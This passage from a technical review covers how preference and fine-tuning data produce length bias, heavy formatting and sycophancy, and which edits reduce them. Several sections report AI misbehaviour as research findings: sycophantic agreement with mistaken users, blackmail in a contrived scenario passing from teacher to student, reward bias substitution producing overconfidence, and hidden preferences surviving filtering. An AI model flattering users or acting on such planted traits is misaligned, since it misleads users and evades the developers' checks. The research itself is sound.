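About 50 test pairs were enough to rank the training data for length, so a cleaner test could have reserved the remaining pairs, more than 2,500, for grading. The experiment also compared the edited datasets only with the biased and original labels, so it doesn't show what removing the same pairs, or swapping the labels on random ones, would have done.

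### An editing procedure

These experiments suggest an order of work for someone who has a ranked list and enough compute to retrain.

1. Divide the test prompts into three sets before scoring any training pairs. Use the first to rank the pairs, the second to decide how many to edit and the third only for the final result. Choosing the best of several edits on one set of prompts makes that edit look better than it is.

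2. Have people review a sample without seeing the labels or scores. A reasonable sample is 100 flagged pairs and 100 random ones, shuffled together, with the two responses in random order and ties allowed. The flagged pairs should come from every depth of the list, because the top is usually more accurate than the rest. With 100 pairs, a share near one half has a standard error of five percentage points.

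3. Choose the edit according to what the reviewers found. Swap pairs that they individually judged wrong, or groups in which nearly all the sampled labels were wrong. Remove groups in which right and wrong labels are mixed. Pairs that they call ties can stay in the data with a tie loss. If a label is right but the pair still strengthens the trait, lower its weight or remove it, because swapping it would teach the model an error.

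4. Increase the dose gradually and retrain from the SFT checkpoint each time. Goodfire edited 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, or roughly 1%, 3% and 8% of the data. If the ranking is sound, the trait should keep falling as the dose rises, until removing or swapping more pairs mainly adds side effects.

5. Apply the same edit to the same number of random pairs. The control for a swap has to be a random swap, since random swaps weaken every preference in the data. In a large dataset with the same 70/30 split as the ten length pairs, swapping a random 8% of the labels would lower $w$ from 0.847 to about 0.70. That is a 17% reduction in length bias without any tracing at all, and the model's preference for accuracy would suffer too. A random removal has no such effect on average.

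6. Measure the trait on the unused prompts, and include cases where the opposite behavior would be a mistake. For length, these are questions that need a long answer. For sycophancy, they are conversations in which the user is right, since a model that contradicts everyone would pass a test made up only of mistaken users.

7. Check abilities that the edit wasn't supposed to touch. Goodfire used tests of mathematics, instruction following and the refusal of harmless requests. Because the loss in mathematics appeared only after swapping, these checks should cover every type of edit and every dose.

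The random control is the step most likely to change the conclusion. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post about supervised training data, describes attempts to filter out behaviors such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviors, none of the attribution methods did better than removing documents at random. The methods included language-model judges, probes and EK-FAC.

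## What retraining does to length, formatting and sycophancy

Several groups have edited preference data or changed the preference loss, retrained a model, and measured whether its responses became less verbose, less heavily formatted or less sycophantic. They usually chose what to change with a simple rule or a trained classifier. Min and colleagues selected pairs by influence but retrained only reward models. Blank and colleagues used attribution to choose which pairs to remove from an assistant's training data, and its sycophancy hardly changed.

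### Formatting

DPO on Dolci makes a model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B many times to prevent this, targeting one of the five styles in each run.

The whole-pair filter used a simple rule based on text patterns to choose which pairs to drop. The token filter applied classifiers to the model's activations to find the tokens associated with the style, and dropped only those. If an accurate answer puts a key term in bold, a token filter can remove the formatting and still let the model learn from the rest of the answer.

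Reward shaping keeps all the text and changes the loss. A classifier gives each response a score $s$ for how strongly it displays the style, and training adds the difference between the two scores to the pair's margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[s(y^+) - s(y^-)]\big)$$

Without the added term, every pair starts DPO with a weight of 0.5. The term lowers the weight of pairs that reward formatting and raises the weight of pairs that penalize it. For example, if the chosen response has more bold text and the term is 2, the weight drops to 0.12. If the rejected response has more bold text and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88.

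Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how far each one moved a style's frequency from the DPO model's level (0% recovery) back to the SFT model's (100%). If the SFT model used bold in 40% of its answers, the DPO model in 80% and the retrained model in 50%, the recovery would be 75%. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. Whole-pair filtering, activation steering and inoculation prompting did less well. Inoculation prompting asks for the style in the training prompt so that the model learns to use it only on request. The choice of classifier strongly affected every method that used one.

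This comparison also counts reductions in styles that a run did not target, so a method that suppresses all formatting scores well. When the researchers measured targeted and untargeted styles separately, they found strong spillover into untargeted styles with every method. Linear classifiers trained to detect one style behaved more like detectors of formatting in general. Single sparse-autoencoder features caused less spillover but also reduced formatting less, possibly because the autoencoder splits a style such as bold text into several features for different contexts. Spillover is harmless if a developer wants plainer answers overall, but not if they want fewer emojis and the same number of tables.

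Token filtering depends on the trait showing up in particular words. Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in about 5% of the data and found that token filtering was less reliable for broad traits, such as overconfidence, than for mentions of goblins. Removing the planted pairs would have worked, since only ordinary data would have remained.

On unaltered data, whole-pair filtering did reduce compliance with harmful requests. A classifier ranked the Dolci pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the chosen one did, and the researchers dropped the top 5%. DPO on the full dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from 15.7% to 21.7%, while DPO on the filtered dataset left it at 15.6%. Reward shaping lowered the rate to 4.0%, but the model then complied with only 84% of harmless requests, compared with 96% after filtering. These figures come from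 the best setting for each method, and the paper's main results do not include a comparison in which a random 5% of pairs was removed.

### Flattery about physics and other narrow behaviors

Bhalla and colleagues had less success with the four narrow behaviors that their analysis of prompt clusters had found in Dolci. They tested each on 100 prompts:

| Behavior | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping, best setting |
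|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for users' physics ideas (score from 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not reported | 1.80 |
| Fan-fiction tropes (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Not reported |
| Invented links (count) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Naming the benchmark a question came from | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

Simple text searches identified the pairs to remove for fan fiction and links, and a prompt cluster identified those for benchmark knowledge. For physics, reward shaping used a direction in the model's activations that represents praise. This removed 44% of the increase, but the result was not statistically significant. The only statistically significant reduction was in invented links, where removing nearly 10,000 pairs whose chosen response contained a link eliminated just 15% of the increase.

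The researchers' explanation is that these behaviors combine multiple concepts. Praise for physics ideas involves a kind of prompt and a kind of response, and it overlaps with politeness and legitimate agreement, so an edit aimed at one concept can't isolate it. Goodfire acknowledges that it could not fully remove the physics flattery and says that developing better methods for such context-specific behavior is an urgent goal.

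The intervention may have been too weak. The praise score fell from 2.17 at the lowest shaping strength to 1.80 at the highest, so a stronger setting might have reduced it further.

Alternatively, the physics pairs may not be the main source. In one of them, the chosen response opens with "Great questions!" and assures the user that they are on the right track. If the models that wrote the chosen responses usually write this way, pairs on other subjects could teach the same habit. Training on Dolci without the physics cluster and then asking the model physics questions would test this.

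### General sycophancy

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in general, which they measured with 15 tests from three public collections. DPO had barely changed these scores, and reward shaping brought them back to roughly the SFT level. Stronger shaping lowered accuracy on other tasks without reducing sycophancy further. The researchers conclude that Dolci contains too little sycophantic data for their methods to work with.

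*Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests a different reason, that models learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. It measured three open model families after each stage of training. For OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised agreement with users' opinions from 79.6% to 81.8%, abandonment of correct answers from 60.5% to 63.8%, and a measure of social sycophancy from 83.9% to 87.9%. Removing every preference pair would only return the model to the SFT level, so a perfect filter could lower these rates by at most two to four points.

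Yet Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophancy in the same model from 12% to 32% when challenges only said the answer was wrong, such as "Are you sure?" The type of challenge probably explains the difference. In their appendix, when the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so there was almost no room for an increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used rebuttals with justifications and citations, which may also have been hard for the SFT model to resist.

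Blank and colleagues tried to trace the increase in sycophancy on the simpler challenges by ranking Dolci's pairs with the difference-vector probe, which had worked for harmful compliance in OLMo 2. But removing up to 60,000 pairs, about 23% of the dataset, had little effect on sycophancy.

Their training runs on random subsets help explain why. Using only the pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, they got these rates:

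| Randomly chosen Qwen pairs | Sycophancy after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the full DPO stage. If the 60,000 removed pairs had the same mix as the full dataset, around 96,000 of the 125,000 Qwen pairs would have remained, and the table suggests that sycophancy would not have fallen. Removing the flagged pairs could have reduced sycophancy only if they contributed much more to it than the others.

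Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread throughout the dataset. A poor ranking could produce the same result, and the probe may have been a poor fit because the test answers were only a few tokens long, while Dolci's responses are often much longer. But a second method, Logit-Linear Selection, which scores pairs using a system prompt, also failed. Training on the 25,000 Qwen pairs it selected raised sycophancy less than three points more than training on 25,000 random ones, and with OLMo 3's own training settings there was no difference.

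### Changing who writes the responses

Replacing the models that wrote the responses had a much larger effect. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from the Qwen pairs, generated new responses with different models, and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. They used a rule to decide which model wrote each response and did not use attribution.

| Chosen / rejected responses written by | Sycophancy after DPO | Accuracy on MMLU |
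|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B (original) | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-32B (reversed) | 0.6% | 39.3% |

The 38.1% comes from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives 35%. Across 15 combinations of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' own sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend choosing writers that are about equally sycophantic. Their explanation may be incomplete, though. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, so by their formula, pairing it with Qwen3-32B should have produced a more sycophantic model than pairing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-32B, but it produced a much less sycophantic one. A large gap in ability between the two writers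 may have a separate effect.

Reversing the labels lowered accuracy on MMLU by 18 points. Some of the drop was an artifact of a 16-token limit, which cut off many of the model's now wordier answers before they named an option. Even so, only about 50% of the readable answers were correct. The reversed model also still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option, so the 0.6% rate applies only to the simpler kind of challenge.

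### Adding pairs against sycophancy

A developer can also leave the existing data alone and add comparisons that teach the opposite behavior. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes such an experiment. Each trivia question produced two pairs, one where the user's opinion was right and one where it was wrong, so that the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A control run used the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels to separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of extra training.

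A model can fit the added pairs and still not behave as intended. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers built pairs for Qwen3-8B using a judge that classified whether an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The training statistics showed that DPO was optimizing its objective, but the trained model still missed the target rate of endorsement on open-ended questions.

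### Length

No published study appears to have removed the preference pairs flagged by influence analysis, retrained an assistant and measured the length of its answers. The closest evidence is Min and colleagues' relabeling experiment, which covered only the reward model.

The simplest edit is to balance the data so that the longer response wins exactly half the time. Doing this only by removing pairs would discard about 11% of WebGPT and 26% of RLCD, based on Singhal and colleagues' counts. But equal counts do not guarantee an unbiased model, so balancing also has to account for the size of the length differences. Suppose that in half of the pairs the longer response has 100 extra words and wins, and in the other half it has 10 extra words and loses. A reward model that scores only length would then learn a coefficient of about 0.028 per word, and would give a response with 100 extra words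 a 94% chance of winning.

Another approach keeps every pair and puts the length difference into the DPO loss, as Ryan Park and colleagues did in 2024. This is reward shaping with length as the score:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)]\big)$$

In the ten-pair model, the best fit is now $w + \alpha = 0.847$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.847 removes the length bias, which otherwise took four deletions or two swaps. A larger value creates a bias toward short answers. In a linear model with a separate coefficient for quality, the added term changes only the length coefficient, while deleting pairs may also change the quality coefficient. But if length partly stands in for some aspect of quality that the model doesn't represent separately, removing the length coefficient removes that information too.

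Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs in which length or another surface trait varies and the content stays the same. In the ten-pair model, adding four pairs in which the shorter response wins would even the count at seven to seven and reduce $w$ to zero without deleting any pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on added pairs that contrast a response with a more biased version of it. This brought the models' preferences closer to human ones. The added pairs need the same checks as rewritten test pairs.

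Researchers can also correct a reward model's scores after training. A method from 2025 fits a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favored shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On grade-school math, all five favored longer responses.

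The difference matters because an assistant only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts tend to get both longer answers and higher scores, and a curve fitted across prompts includes that pattern in its estimate of length bias. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, quality on AlpacaEval improved for two reward models and worsened for two others. For one model, accuracy on the math problems dropped 3.6 points.

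### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call a related failure *reward bias substitution*. A correction removes one bias from the reward, and optimization then amplifies another trait that the reward model also scores highly. The corrected trait improves, so the replacement is easy to miss.

Their main example is the reinforcement learning experiment in which a length penalty made a small Llama model overconfident. The penalty was $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens, and they trained four models with different seeds at each strength:

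| Measurement | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so that test alone would have missed the problem.

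The size of the penalty could explain this. At $\lambda = 8$, the penalty for a 30-token explanation of why an answer is uncertain is 2.4 points of reward. Unless the explanation raises the reward model's score by more than that, training will favor leaving it out. Reward models also tend to score confident wording higher, so the shorter version may gain points for tone.

Sycophancy could also become a substitute. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favor endorsement. The reinforcement learning experiment showed no significant change in how often the model abandoned its answers under pressure, but that is a different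 form of sycophancy.

The researchers also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction but different reference models. The correction succeeds in one case. In the others, it improves quality but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another and lowers quality, or goes too far and lowers quality by itself. The four cases look the same on the test data because they differ in the responses that the trained policy writes.

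This theorem is about corrections to the reward, but editing the comparisons can cause the same problem. Min and colleagues tested their relabeled reward models on held-out pairs, which cannot show whether an assistant trained on the new scores would give shorter answers, become overconfident, or both.

Researchers can check an edit by comparing responses generated with and without it. For a reward model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend picking the best of many sampled answers or running a short round of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two reference models from different families. The results should include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness, regardless of which trait the edit targeted. They should also include the scale of the reward scores, because a correction that changes the scale also changes how far the policy moves from its reference model. Doubling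 every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving $\beta$.

Published work rarely includes this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement in the trained policy but didn't track enough other traits to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the trained policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. Even the full check can rule out substitution only among the traits measured.

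## Traits that survive when the flagged data is gone

Removing flagged pairs hardly changed OLMo 3's sycophancy. A poor ranking of the pairs could explain that, but removal can also fail when the ranking is good. The trait may come from most of the data, the model may have had it before preference training, or training may amplify whatever bias toward it remains after the removal.

### Filtering that did no better than chance

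The fullest evidence on the first two explanations comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee took OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and trained a low-rank adapter on about 25,000 examples from the model's SFT data. They chose seven behaviors that had changed after this training: using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, giving politically liberal answers, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

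For each behavior, they ranked the examples with a language-model judge, a probe, a method based on Goodfire's activation differences, and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusal. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviors, because the training run had largely failed to turn it into an assistant.

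Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". After 2,500 top-ranked examples were removed, the model told users no less often that their feelings are valid. For bold text, Rosser and Lee also tried deleting the formatting marks but keeping the examples, and the model used bold in as many answers as before.

A control dataset with a known source of misalignment tested the rankings themselves. It mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned in unrelated contexts, with 6,000 ordinary ones. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

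| Ranking | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples found only imperfectly predicts the effect of retraining. The control is also much easier than the real task, because half of the data is bad and all of it concerns one recognizable subject. The control therefore shows that the methods were working, but not that they could find a rare or subtle cause.

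One commenter on the post called the title mildly misleading, and the reply conceded that the results don't apply to pretraining data. Another ran a quick replication with Claude and found that removing bold did help when applied to the right examples. This commenter said the original experiment had changed only the coding data. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with the 29% that the study had measured before fine-tuning. The commenter warned that different test questions could explain the gap and that the replication might contain subtle errors. The bold result is therefore unsettled, but the results for the other behaviors don't depend on it.

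Some of this carries over to preference data. Comparisons can be just as redundant as single examples, and filtering preference pairs has also worked best on refusal, in both OLMo 2 and Dolci. But DPO starts from a checkpoint that already behaves like an assistant, so switching into that role can't explain much of what DPO adds. Developers can also reverse a comparison, which they can't do with a supervised example.

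### When most of the data carries the signal

Removing flagged data works only if too little remains to teach the trait. When Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on a random 5% of their bad career advice, about 295 examples, the model became slightly more misaligned than one trained on all 5,900. Since so few examples were enough, it is unsurprising that removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only five percentage points.

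Yet some examples taught the trait more strongly than others. One selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%. The researchers also sorted the data by influence, cut it into tenths and trained on each tenth separately. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. With 12 seeds per filter, noise is an unlikely explanation. The influence scores were informative, but the trait survived the removal of flagged examples because many of the remaining ones could also teach it.

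Similar problems appear in distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind studied traits that pass from teacher to student even after filtering. One was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, using either the original answers or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the new answers transferred the confusion. The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date.

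| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Appears |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Disappears |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

The same answers are removed in the second and third rows, but only in the second are they replaced with other answers to the same prompts. When the prompts are missing too, the student model seems to rely on related habits learned from Gemini's other answers. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, using 540 prompts that led to role-play. They can't yet tell whether the student infers a whole character from the remaining answers or generalizes from milder examples of the behavior.

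They also point out that attribution works poorly with this kind of redundancy, since most methods estimate the effect of removing only a few examples. For preference data, the equivalent of their swap would be to keep the flagged prompts and have different models write new responses. Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses for all the Qwen prompts, but nobody appears to have tried this on a small flagged set.

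How often traits pass through distillation is still unclear. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the effect with public models for negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) trained students on a teacher that rationalized its choices. The students learned to rationalize breaking a rule even from dilemmas in which no answer broke one, so a filter for violations would have had nothing to remove. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), however, students that were taught financial reasoning by a heavily censored Chinese model were no more censored than the model they started from.

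One proposed explanation for why traits survive filtering is subliminal learning, which Anthropic described in 2025. A student model can pick up a teacher's preference for owls by training on number sequences the teacher generated, but only if both models share the same base. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations, so the DeepMind team takes its results as evidence against this explanation.

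In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed the animal that models named as their favorite without using a teacher. They trained the models to predict random numbers and used influence estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between seeds and data orders, so in such cases a list of responsible examples from one run is of little use for the next.

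A trait that readers can't see in the text may still depend heavily on a few examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden preference can pass to a student model despite many kinds of filtering. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) used the *Phantom Transfer* data as a testbed because each of the 4,000 affected answers has a clean twin. An AI-written summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), gives the results of replacing 1% of the affected answers, about 40, with their twins. Before the replacement, the student mentioned the hidden subject 63% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when a new method called SwapMagic chose which answers to replace, 37% with MAGIC, 54% with a language-model judge and 61% with random choice.

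Here too, replacing flagged comparisons with clean versions generally worked better than deleting them, though part of the benefit came from adding clean data. Ordinary preference data doesn't come with such clean versions. According to Barlark, the researchers call the testbed unrealistically favorable, and their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

### Traits that were there already

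Rosser and Lee think that fine-tuning mostly brought out behaviors the model had already learned. The 100 billion tokens used in mid-training included instruction data that later reappeared in OLMo's SFT set. Most of the seven behaviors appeared even when they fine-tuned only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems brought refusal back, which is good evidence that those examples teach it.

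Part of the measured change in behavior was a change in competence. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant-like answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee counted only the usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the gap between the two models closed for some behaviors and narrowed for most of the others.

In another test, which is easy to reuse, they took answers from the released OLMo 3 model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. It mostly showed the same behaviors, except for refusal and validation of feelings, which fine-tuning had probably taught. Filtering was also somewhat more effective when they started from OLMo before mid-training, as one would expect if mid-training had supplied the behaviors.

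This explanation doesn't fit validation of feelings well. The model seems to have learned that trait during fine-tuning, but very few examples display it, and removing the flagged ones did not eliminate it. The more likely cause is a weak signal spread across many examples.

Deleting preference pairs can't be expected to reduce a trait below its level in the SFT checkpoint, but reversing or adding pairs can.

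### How a small tilt grows

Even if an edit removes most of a bias from the comparisons, later optimization can turn the remainder into a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and let $p$ be the share of the SFT checkpoint's answers that agree with the user. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers and $M_0$ the average over answers that correct the user. For the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective, the agreement rate changes by

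$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1-M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

Agreement therefore rises whenever $M_1$ exceeds $M_0$, and the constant $\beta$ determines how much a small difference in reward matters.

Suppose the checkpoint agrees 20% of the time, and raters judge 1,000 pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer, choosing the agreeing answer 550 times. If all answers of each type score the same, the reward model learns a gap of $\log(550/450) = 0.20$ in favor of agreeing answers. The table shows what happens as a developer deletes pairs that the agreeing answer won.

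| Agreeing wins / correcting wins | Reward gap | Agreement at $\beta = 0.1$ | Agreement at $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 / 450 | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |
| 500 / 450 | 0.11 | 42% | 67% |
| 460 / 450 | 0.02 | 24% | 28% |
| 450 / 450 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

At the weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.05$, deleting half of the surplus still leaves nearly two thirds of the increase. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so these figures overstate the effect. The increase also depends on the starting rate. If the checkpoint initially agreed 1% of the time, the full gap of 0.20 would raise the rate to only 7% at $\beta = 0.1$.

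If the reward model can score every response independently, the reward gap can come only from mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, because comparing two answers of the same kind reveals nothing about agreement. The paper summarizes mixed pairs with the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

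Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average if and only if $B$ is positive.

Counting wins can give the wrong sign. Imagine one agreeing answer and ten corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The tenth correction is so clear that the agreeing answer beats it only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.60. The agreeing answer wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but

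$$B = 0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.09$$

so the average reward favors correcting the user. Now suppose that someone drops the pairs with the tenth correction because the model already fits them easily. $B$ jumps to 0.41, and the cleaned data favors agreement.

Average rewards matter most when optimization is weak. Strong optimization depends more on the highest rewards, so a few answers that agree with the user and score very high can raise sycophancy, even if such answers score lower on average than corrections.

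Someone looking for the source of sycophancy should therefore start with the mixed pairs from prompts in which the user is wrong. Both the pairs where agreement won and those where correction won need inspection, because losing a few decisive corrections can do as much harm as adding many mild wins for agreement. Estimating $B$ directly takes repeated judgments of the same pair, since a probability can't be read from a single label. A shortcut is to sample agreeing and correcting answers and average the reward model's margins between them. This average is again the margin on matched responses, and it equals $B$ if the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly.

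If the reward model fits imperfectly, a larger tilt is needed to guarantee a gap in favor of agreement. For example, if the relevant probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model's average error on mixed pairs is 0.02, $B$ must exceed $0.02/(0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.22$. A 55% preference falls just short of that. A lack of mixed pairs also doesn't rule out a dataset as the source of a trait, as OLMo 3's Qwen pairs showed.

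The researchers tested the prediction on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

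The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, which is a penalty on agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the example with 550 wins, the penalty is 0.20, the same as the reward gap. The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. Using it requires a detector that can recognize agreement reliably even while training exploits the detector's mistakes.

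### Signs to look for before retraining

A few measurements can suggest whether a trait comes from a small part of the data. The first is the trait's level in the SFT checkpoint. If it is already high, or if the checkpoint readily continues the trait when given the start of a DPO answer, deleting the flagged comparisons is unlikely to remove much of the trait. The start of an answer can itself elicit the trait, so it helps to compare the results with those from a few neutral openings.

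The distribution of influence scores gives another clue. For the pairs with positive scores $s_i$, one can calculate an effective number of contributors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If 50,000 pairs all have the same score, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 50,000. If 500 of them score 10 and the rest score 0.01, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 600. A few very long responses can also make $N_{\text{eff}}$ small, so it is useful to compare it with the value for an unrelated trait.

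A small number is more informative if the same pairs rank high in another training run. In the bad-advice study, influence scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so the ranking reflected something stable about the examples. Correlations with scores from other models were much lower, and some were negative. If the top pairs change with every seed, either the scores are mostly noise or the trait has no fixed set of sources.

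Reading the top pairs alongside a random sample also helps. A subject, source or type of request shared by the top pairs but not the random sample suggests a concentrated cause and gives the developer a group to test. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the cause may still be a few pairs with no visible connection to the trait.

The most informative test takes two small DPO runs, one on a random tenth of the pairs and one on equally many pairs from a subject unrelated to the trait, such as coding. If the trait reaches nearly its full strength in both runs, removing the top 10% of any ranking is unlikely to help, and the compute is better used for new responses or added comparisons. If only the random tenth produces the trait, the cause probably lies outside the coding pairs, and the same test on other subjects can narrow the search.
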